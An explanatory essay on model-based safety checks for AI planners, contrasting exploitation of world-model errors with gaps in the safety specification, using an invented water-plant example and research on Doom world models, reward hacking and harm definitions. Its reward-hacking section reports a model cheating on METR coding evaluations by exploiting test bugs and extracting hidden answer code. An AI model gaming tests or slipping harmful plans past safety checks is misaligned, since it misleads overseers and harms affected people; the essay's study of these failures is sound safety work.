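# Exploiting world-model error versus exploiting gaps in the safety specification

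## What are the parts of a model-based safety check, and how can each be wrong?

A model-based safety check approves or rejects an AI system's plans before the system acts on them. A model of the system's surroundings predicts what a plan would do, and a rule classifies the predicted result as acceptable or unacceptable. Engineers already build such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, whose surroundings they can describe fairly well. Some AI safety researchers want to extend the method to far more general systems.

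A harmful plan can pass a model-based safety check in two ways. The model can wrongly predict that the plan's consequences will be safe, or it can predict harmful consequences correctly but the safety rule fails to exclude them. These faults need different repairs. For example, if the rule omits a poison, a more accurate model won't stop a plan that releases it. Adding the poison to the rule will stop the plan only if the model predicts the release.

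### The guaranteed-safe framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the architecture in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the weakness of testing, which can miss dangerous behaviour even when testers search hard for it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. For any system that could do serious damage, Dalrymple and colleagues ask developers for a quantitative argument that the system is safe, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear plants.

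"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one "equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee" that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The verifier must show that the system "satisfies the specification with respect to the world model". The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution if possible.

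One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification is meant to rule out sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The machine might release a dangerous sequence because the world model predicted its effects incorrectly, or because the specification covered pathogens but omitted toxic chemicals.

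A proof "with respect to the world model" applies to the real world only so far as the model is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that formal verification in general gives complete certainty only under specified assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

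The formula has no term for a mistake in the specification. With a perfect model, ε is zero and the plan is certain to satisfy the rule, even if the rule is mistaken.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into this line of work, but its *Safeguarded AI* programme turned towards verification tools in late 2025 and towards cybersecurity in 2026. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that this was partly because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on such checks had become less likely. World models that a system learns from data and a verifier can formally analyse are still a research aim. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a vision for the next generation of agents.

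### The four parts

The *planner* searches for the action or plan with the best predicted result, such as the cheapest dosing schedule for a water plant. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build it. Nobody has to understand its inner workings, because the verifier must approve every output before it is used. If the other parts are right, a poor planner wastes money but does no harm.

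The *world model*, written M, predicts the consequences of a plan, while M* stands for how the world really behaves. The paper ranks world models by how much trust they deserve. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom, causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. Learned models tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data. Even a perfect model of physics would leave some questions open, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The framework therefore allows a set of models instead of one, and a developer can then require a plan to pass under every model in the set (worst-case planning).

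One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. The paper gives three answers. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where less is known. Second, an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second answer is weaker, because a good model inside a capable AI system is not yet one that a verifier can use. The third is stronger, and having an explicit model separate from the safety rule is also what allows an investigator to ask whether the prediction or the rule was at fault.

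The *safety specification*, written S, is the rule that sorts predicted outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. It differs from a reward function, which gives states and actions a numerical score and is usually the objective in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A planner can always try to push an unbounded score higher. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is nothing left to optimise once it does.

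S* is the intended standard, meaning the judgement of harm that the people who wrote S were trying to capture. That judgement is hard to write down. The paper's appendix offers a definition, only as a starting point, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For drinking water, the default might be the ordinary quality of the supply. Somebody still has to choose the default and put a value on each outcome. The paper places these values inside the causal model, but in the terms used here they belong to the specification, because they record what counts as bad and don't predict what will happen. A *specification gap* is an outcome that is acceptable under S but harmful under S*.

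The *verifier* proves that a plan meets S, or bounds the probability that it does, when M computes the plan's consequences. It can fail too. The paper ranks verifiers from ad hoc testing up to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of its eleven levels give strong guarantees. But the verifier is the easiest part to make trustworthy, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that may have taken enormous effort to find. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple adds that a trusted proof checker is harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Ammann expects that as verification improves, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The rest of the analysis therefore assumes a sound verifier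 and covers faults in M or S.

### The approval rule and the substitution test

The framework's formal definition deals in probabilities. Its specification gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for every situation. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the answer falls within a permitted range. The real environment appears nowhere in the formula. A simpler version, with one plan, one predicted outcome and a yes-or-no verdict, is enough to show where things go wrong:

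- Plan a passes the check if S(M(a)) = "safe".
- Plan a does harm if S*(M*(a)) = "harm".

The check applies the written rule to the predicted outcome, but whether a plan does harm depends on the intended standard and the real outcome. If a plan passes the check and still does harm, there must be an error in the world model M, the specification S, or both.

*Model exploitation* means choosing an action because errors in the world model make it look better or safer than it is. *Specification exploitation* means choosing an action whose real outcome lies in a specification gap. Neither term implies that the planner intends to deceive anyone, since a planner can do both just by searching for the best-scoring plan that the safety check approves.

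To sort individual cases, this text uses a device of its own, the *substitution test*, which is not part of the guaranteed-safe framework. Take a harmful plan that passed. Replace M by M*, leave S alone, and see whether the check would now have rejected the plan. Then put M back, replace S by S*, and look again. There are four possible results:

- Only the true model blocks the plan. The written rule forbids what really happens, and the prediction concealed it.
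- Only the true standard blocks the plan. The prediction already contains the harm, and the rule permits it.
- Either one blocks the plan.
- Neither one alone blocks the plan, and only the two together do.

### A water plant with five plans

An invented example shows all four results. An AI planner runs the dosing at a water treatment plant and looks for the plan that saves the most money. The plant's written rule limits only the chlorine at the tap, but the intended standard also prohibits toxic by-products and toxic substitutes for chlorine. All five plans below pass the check with the written rule and the faulty model. The two verdict columns show whether each plan still passes when only the rule or only the model is repaired.

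| Plan | Saving | Predicted result, M(a) | Real result, M*(a) | Model corrected, S(M*(a)) | Rule corrected, S*(M(a)) | What blocks the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | Water dilutes a chlorine surge before the tap | Excess chlorine at the tap | Reject | Pass | Only the true model |
| D | 28 | A toxic by-product breaks down | The by-product reaches the tap | Pass | Pass | Neither alone |
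| E | 27 | A by-product spike, chlorine within the limit | Excess chlorine at the tap | Reject | Reject | Either |
| C | 25 | A toxic substitute at the tap, chlorine within the limit | As predicted | Pass | Reject | Only the true standard |
| A | 10 | Clean water | As predicted | Pass | Pass | Nothing to block |

The planner picks plan B, which saves 30, and excess chlorine comes out of the taps. Suppose the engineers trace the accident to the dilution forecast and replace the model with a perfect one, but keep the same rule. The check now rejects B and E, so the planner picks plan D, which saves 28, and the town gets the toxic by-product. The corrected model predicts this outcome accurately, but the chlorine rule doesn't prohibit it.

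Suppose instead that they rewrite the rule to match the intended standard but keep the old model. The check now rejects E and C, but the planner still picks B because the model still predicts that the surge will be diluted. Anyone who judged the new rule by the plant's behaviour would see no change and might conclude that the old rule had been fine.

When both are corrected, only plan A passes, and the saving drops to 10. Either repair alone cuts the number of harmful plans that pass from four to two. This doesn't make the plant safer, because the planner picks the passing plan with the largest saving, and plan A, the only harmless one, saves the least.

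Plan E gets through only because both parts are wrong, so correcting either would stop it, whereas either error alone is enough to let plan D through. This makes it hard to say which error is to blame for the approval of plan D. The paper's appendix uses a simplified account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would have changed the second. By that measure, neither the faulty model nor the faulty rule caused the approval of plan D, since correcting only one would still leave the plan approved. The appendix notes that the full definition of causation is more complicated, partly because it has to handle cases like this.

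Both definitions of exploitation depend on the real outcome. Plans B and E actually result in excess chlorine, which the written rule forbids, so both are model exploitation. Plans C and D have outcomes the rule permits, so both are specification exploitation. The corrected rule would have stopped plan E, but only because of a predicted by-product spike that never occurs. The substitution test also shows whether repairing one part would have been enough.

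Monitoring during operation also gives different results in each case. Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann recommend comparing incoming observations with the model's predictions, and the 2024 paper proposes handing control to a trustworthy backup system when they diverge. Under plan B, a chlorine sensor's readings would soon differ from the forecast. Under plan C, every reading would match, so the monitor would raise no alarm while the toxic substitute reached the taps. Plan D would set off an alarm only if the plant had a sensor for the by-product, and operators have little reason to install one when the plant's rule covers only chlorine.

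### When the true standard has nothing to judge

The second half of the test applies S* to M(a), which means judging the model's predicted outcome by the intended standard. This is easy in the water plant, because the model tracks by-products and substitutes even though the rule does not mention them. If the model tracked only chlorine, its forecast for plan C would show only that chlorine was within the limit. Poisoned water fails the intended standard, but the forecast would contain no information about poison, so S*(M(C)) would have no definite answer. It would be equally fair to call the omission a fault in the model or a consequence of the narrow rule.

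In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a gap in the safety specification can excuse a matching gap in the world model. They require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and to cover the effects relevant to it. Both requirements refer to the specification the developers actually have, so a model that represents only chlorine is detailed enough for a rule that mentions only chlorine. They also note that a coarser model can make verification easier, with some loss of accuracy, which gives developers a reason to leave detail out.

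The substitution test therefore assumes that S* can judge the outcomes M describes. People who write the model and the specification by hand can check this by seeing whether the model's list of variables omits anything they care about. A system that learns both from data may have no such list.

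## How does a planner end up choosing the actions its world model gets wrong?

In the water plant, the planner picked plan B because of a false forecast about a chlorine surge. It compared plans by their predicted results, and a forecast error in a plan's favour improves its predicted result as much as a real advantage does.

### Selection on error

A model's predicted value for a plan is the plan's real value plus an error. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and overestimating a plan's value makes it more likely to be picked. So the chosen plan's value is overestimated on average, even if the errors average zero over all plans.

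For example, suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the prediction for the best-looking plan will be about 2.5 too high. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9 too high. Searching more plans raises the predicted value of the chosen plan but not its actual value.

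The same thing happens when plans have to pass a safety limit. Suppose every available plan really exceeds the limit by three standard deviations of the model's error. A single plan has about a 1 in 740 chance of a forecast wrong enough to let it pass. A planner that tries 100 plans has about a 13% chance of finding one that passes, and a planner that tries 10,000 should find about 13. All of the plans that pass are harmful, and even a sound verifier will approve them.

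In practice, plans differ in quality. If their real values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 10,000 plans will look about 5.4 better than average and will really be about 2.7 better. Half of its apparent advantage is error, but it is still a good plan, and a longer search would probably find a slightly better one. Similar plans also tend to share the same errors, so a search over 10,000 variations on one idea is less likely to find a large error than a search over 10,000 unrelated plans. A longer search makes the real outcome worse only if errors are larger among the plans it reaches than among ordinary plans, which is often the case with learned world models.

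### Long plans and unfamiliar situations

Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, reports that learned models can predict a single step fairly well even for policies somewhat different from the one that collected the data. But when each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, small errors compound. For example, if each step enlarges the existing error by 5% and adds 0.01, the total is about 0.13 after 10 steps and about 26 after 100. Without the 5% growth, it would be 1 after 100 steps. Janner's remedy is to make only short predictions, starting from states that the real system has visited. This limits the error, but the predictions miss any consequence that takes longer to appear.

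Developers train a world model on records of past behaviour, but a planner can propose actions that appear nowhere in those records. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), optimised action sequences take the model into situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Its errors there are large and accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Training has already removed many of the errors in familiar situations, so a search for high predicted values will tend to find unfamiliar situations whose value the model overestimates.

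This also limits what the guaranteed-safe formula (1 − ε)ⁿ can show. The formula needs an ε that holds at every step of the plan under review. An error rate measured on past data doesn't provide one, because the planner may choose a plan that leads to situations the data doesn't cover.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known early demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

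Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the player's action and the game so far. They then trained a very small policy, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned imitation of the game before testing it in the real one.

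In early experiments the policy found ways to cheat. In some games it moved so that the monsters never fired, and when a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. No movement has that effect in the real game. The policy received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that steered the predictions. The objective was sound, since the designers wanted the player to stay alive. By the substitution test, only the true model blocks the plan.

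The prediction network produced a range of possible next states and drew one at random, and a temperature setting controlled how random the draw was. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and averaged its real score over 100 games. The figures after ± show the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
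| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player moving at random scored 210 ± 108 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, policies with nearly perfect scores in the learned game scored slightly lower than that in the real one. The 0.10 row isn't quite a case of exploitation, because at that temperature the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did, so any policy would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they depended on particular movements.

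Added randomness helped by letting the network jump to other possible futures, including those in which a monster fires. It also made cheating less reliable, because a trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions fails when the predictions vary. At a setting of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the policy did better in reality than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the policy learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less. Scores in the learned game fall steadily down the table, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

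### Why better predictions may not help

Researchers have more than one name for this problem. Janner uses *model bias* for the error introduced when a learned model replaces the real environment. Recent papers such as *RENEW* (2026) use *model exploitation* and cite work from 2018 and 2019, including Ha and Schmidhuber's. The newer term emphasizes the planner's search, which turns a scattered error into a consistent one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls any model "exploitable" if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality, and derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can safely look.

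Training a world model to predict better may not be enough to stop a planner from choosing actions the model gets wrong. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers usually train a world model to give a high probability to the next state in the recorded data, but a planner uses the model to find actions that earn a high reward. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. They tested 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, comparing how well each model predicted with how much reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that better predicted an expert's data, but there was no clear trend for data covering the full range of situations.

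Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without harming the predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the model's one-step prediction score improved slightly. Because they looked for such a model on purpose, and on a simple task, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. But it does show that a planner can't necessarily rely on a model just because its average prediction score is good.

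Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training data near the best known path. This improved control when data were scarce, but it requires a good path to start from. Models trained only on data very close to that path did worse because they weren't robust to small deviations.

### Exploitation in recent world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of letting a planner search for longer. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, and a published world model called DINO-WM predicts where a sequence of 25 actions will lead. The planner tries 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, and uses them to generate the next 300. After 30 rounds, it has tried 9,000 sequences in total.

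The researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round on each of 148 problems. The share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. After 30 rounds, the planner failed 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in planning, and the other six failed at most 8%. The door task was one of the worst, partly because some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success.

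Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped only sometimes. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it did not reduce these failures, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Scores computed from the model's own predictions also distinguished failing plans from good ones little better than guessing.

Training a policy inside a world model is also a search, but over policies instead of single plans. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control policies inside a video model with about 5 billion parameters. The success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the success rate in the benchmark environment lagged behind. After they retrained the video model on 1,000 recorded attempts by the improved policy, the two rates agreed better.

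Extra data helped more when it came from the improved policy. With a video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, average success on two sets of tasks was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. This fits the idea that the harmful errors occur in situations the improved policy reaches. However, a learned classifier judged whether each imagined attempt had succeeded, so some of the false successes may have come from the classifier rather than the video model.

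Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found a sharper collapse with a much smaller model of 0.66 million parameters. The policy learned a battle game between two teams of five heroes using only imagined games, and Kieto tested it in the real game after every update. In two runs, it repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to eight wins or fewer over the next four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the imagined game tracked the decline, and the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23.

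The policy was learning to avoid fights. The world model gave too much credit for gaining experience in safety, and the reward function penalized dying. Only the excess credit is an error in the world model. The penalty worked as intended, since deaths in the real game fell, but a policy can survive without winning. A fault in the objective therefore probably contributed to the collapse.

Kieto removed the penalty, kept the policy close to the version with the best real results so far, and continued retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games. The policy then won 70% of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but neither did the opponent when it played against itself. The original world model had predicted the right rate of tower destruction on its training data, but it predicted 1.79 times the real rate in the final policy's games.

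In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by training a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined sequence is. The network learned from comparisons between predicted and recorded video, which gave it information that the world model's predictions don't contain. During policy training, an imagined success earned less reward if the sequence looked unreliable. On two tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose from 67.5% (27 of 40 attempts) to 80% (32 of 40). That is too few attempts to say much about the size of the benefit.

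Some planners hardly exploit their models. On a two-part pendulum swing-up task, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns. This is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning doesn't always remove the problem, though. In the cube task, Tian and colleagues added a check that infers actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. Even with replanning, this check raised success from 70% to 81%.

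### The sign after execution

When a planner has exploited its world model, the outcome of the plan differs from the prediction. Tian and colleagues could look for this difference by running hundreds of failing plans in a simulator. An operator with only the real plant sees the difference after the plan has started, when the chlorine may already have reached the taps.

A model can be wrong even about a plan picked at random, so a difference between the predicted and actual results doesn't prove that the search was responsible. To show that the search selected a plan because of the model's error, an investigator has to compare that plan with others, as Tian and colleagues did with the plans from earlier rounds. Whenever they could compare a failed final plan with an earlier success, the model had predicted a better result for the failed plan.

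Some failures occur even when the model predicts the outcome correctly. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts video of its own actions, and reviews 20 randomly drawn failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In 19 of the familiar-scene failures, the prediction matched the real outcome, such as an object dropped beside its target. In the altered scenes, 13 failures came from misreading the scene. These included cases where the prediction didn't match what happened and cases where the robot grasped the wrong object, as it had predicted. Continuing to train the system on video prediction raised success in the altered scenes by 8% and made no difference in the familiar ones.

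## How can a plan satisfy a safety specification and still cause harm?

If the world model is perfect, every forecast comes true, so a harmful plan can pass the check only if its outcome lies in a specification gap. In the water plant, plans C and D would still pass because the rule limits only chlorine.

Specification gaps have three main sources. The specification may omit a harmful quantity, measure a proxy that tracks the harm only in ordinary conditions, or define harm in a way that misclassifies unusual cases.

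### Omitted quantities and unreliable proxies

A planner that looks for savings tends to find them in whatever the rule omits. Plan C rates better because its substitute is cheap, and the substitute's toxicity doesn't affect the rating.

A *proxy* is a quantity that is easier to define or measure than the harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement of harm in normal situations but stop matching it when a system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built an example in a traffic simulator, where a learned policy controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks let the car merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway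 traffic kept moving and the average speed rose.

Average speed can improve while average journey time gets worse. In a made-up example, 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the last car merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 average 25 metres per second, and the average speed over all 20 rises to 23.75. But once the stopped car has waited ten minutes, the average journey time is at least 68 seconds. The stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount because its own speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit.

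### Formal definitions of harm

Engineers who tried to close every gap at once with a rule that prohibits harm would still have to define "harm" for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the word is vague and has edge cases on which people disagree. The definition would have to settle those cases too.

A common definition in philosophy is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and compare each person's actual outcome with the outcome under the default:

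harm = the average of max(0, value under the default − actual value)

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

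A rule based only on outcomes can't distinguish these treatments, even with a perfect forecast of how many patients will die. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about strictly harmful actions, which they define as actions for which some alternative would do less expected harm and be at least as good for the person overall. Suppose a system's objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and the person's preferences depend at least partly on the outcome. Then some change in how actions lead to outcomes would give a strictly harmful policy the best score, even if the system retrains.

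The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it suggests that a world model may need to predict both what the plan will lead to and what the default action would have led to, and nobody can work that out from outcome statistics alone. The difference can matter in practice. Using a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

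In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm against a default level of well-being, rather than against a default action as in the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, because the actual and default outcomes are the same. Beckers and colleagues count the reaction as harm. If a safety specification used a default action, any plan that matched the default would count as harmless, whatever it led to.

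The baseline also determines whether an omission counts as harm. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he would have been with one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect them, even though the causal facts can be identical in both places. In a more serious case, an AI system misses a patient's operable tumour on a brain scan and the patient dies, although the system reads scans more accurately than people do overall. The family might compare this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found, and the hospital with what its best available policy could have achieved. The definition makes clear that they disagree about the baseline, but it doesn't determine which baseline is right.

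A poor definition of causation can also leave a gap in a safety specification. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. Under a simple test that compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, the bombing did no harm because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed, such as the fact that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone hadn't bombed the camp, so the bombing caused their deaths. A water plant whose safety rule used the simple test could poison a town without breaking the rule if the town's water was about to become poisonous.

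The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its driver needs ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing, he would have been hurt much worse, so the car harmed him but did not *strictly* harm him. If it could also have alerted him, and he would then have swerved clear as he claims, it did strictly harm him. The manufacturer can therefore get a milder verdict by leaving the alert out of the model.

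Richens and colleagues object that this definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general calculation is intractable but expect the models used in practice to be small.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Engineers often find and patch gaps one at a time. With a perfect model, the water plant's planner first picks plan D. If the engineers add plan D's toxic by-product to the rule, the planner picks plan C. If they then ban the substitute used in plan C, only plan A is left. But a real planner has far more than five options, and it might find a slightly different substitute that saves almost as much.

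The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. In his example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy, and each fix they add seems to work until the system finds another option. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it plans to invent a new one. After they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

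Yudkowsky expects harmful plans to satisfy the safety specification when the system searches for actions that serve its goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list every near-equivalent of a banned action, and nobody has given the system an exact account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Nobody can do that for poisons, because the simple word "poisonous" covers a complicated set of molecules.

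A reader objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a goal and then patch it with penalties, so the problem counts against that design, not AI in general. Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced systems to end up searching many options for a maximum anyway. The guaranteed-safe framework allows such a search because it doesn't specify which planner to use.

One possible remedy is a system that learns from a few patches what other restrictions people would want. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* treats this as an open question. A comment on that post mentions an early real case, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko repeatedly found nearby strategies after changes to the rules of a naval wargame.

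### More capable agents, lower intended reward

The car stopped on the ramp comes from an early systematic study of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward it is given but badly on the intended objective. Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents do this more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured both the proxy reward and the intended one. Each agent ran in the same simulator it trained in, so a faulty world model can't explain the results.

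With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned a lower intended reward, usually while their proxy reward rose. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. A designer who extrapolated from smaller agents would not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control and more accurate observations, each on one task. The intended reward fell every time, though only slightly with more accurate observations.

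A proxy can fail in this way even if it usually agrees with the intended reward. Reward hacking occurred in some pairs of proxy and intended reward that had a clear positive correlation, though not in pairs with a very high correlation. The correlation tended to be lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, so a designer who measured it early would have been too confident in the proxy.

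Whether some of these cases count as failures depends on who sets the intended standard. In the insulin task, the proxy rewarded agents for reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger agents did so. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more overall, which matters to a patient who can't afford it. In the Covid task, the larger agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but this had a political downside that the proxy didn't measure. A health official could reasonably call either result a success.

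### Reward hacking in current systems

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

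| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, although it thinks the prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

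In these tasks, the automatic scoring served as the written specification, and the intended standard was an honest solution. The difference between 11.3 and over 270 hours came from attempts that passed the scoring but METR judged to be cheating. Some of these attempts also broke the task's instructions, so a clear instruction doesn't help much if the scoring code doesn't enforce it. However, the tasks tested coding ability and don't show how often a model would get a harmful plan past a safety check.

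In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe other language models that exploited their training rewards, for example by padding answers, flattering the user, inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer, manipulating an AI judge or rewriting tests. They suggest that these all happen because a reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so a valid proof and an invented argument can score the same, and strong optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both omitted quantities and unreliable proxies. Like Pan and colleagues, they are describing reward functions rather than safety specifications.

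### Can better specifications close the gaps?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be very accurate to withstand a strong planner. One of their answers, the fully satisfiable specification, removes the incentive to keep pushing a proxy higher. In the highway example, a rule requiring an average speed of at least 20 metres per second would let the car merge. But if the rule required 22, the car would have to stay on the ramp, so the threshold has to be right. This approach doesn't help when the specification's definition of harm omits a relevant quantity. Plan C fully satisfies the chlorine limit, and the planner still chooses it because it saves money.

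Another answer is to write conservative rules, which accept only safe plans but may reject some safe ones. Arbital recommends listing permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones. A list of approved chemicals would block plan C even if nobody knew that its substitute was toxic. It might not block plan D, since an approved chemical could produce a toxic by-product. For disputed cases, a conservative rule could treat every possible harm as unacceptable, but then the self-driving car would have no acceptable option, because hitting the fence and doing nothing both count as harm. Making a proxy stricter can also backfire, as the higher speed threshold did.

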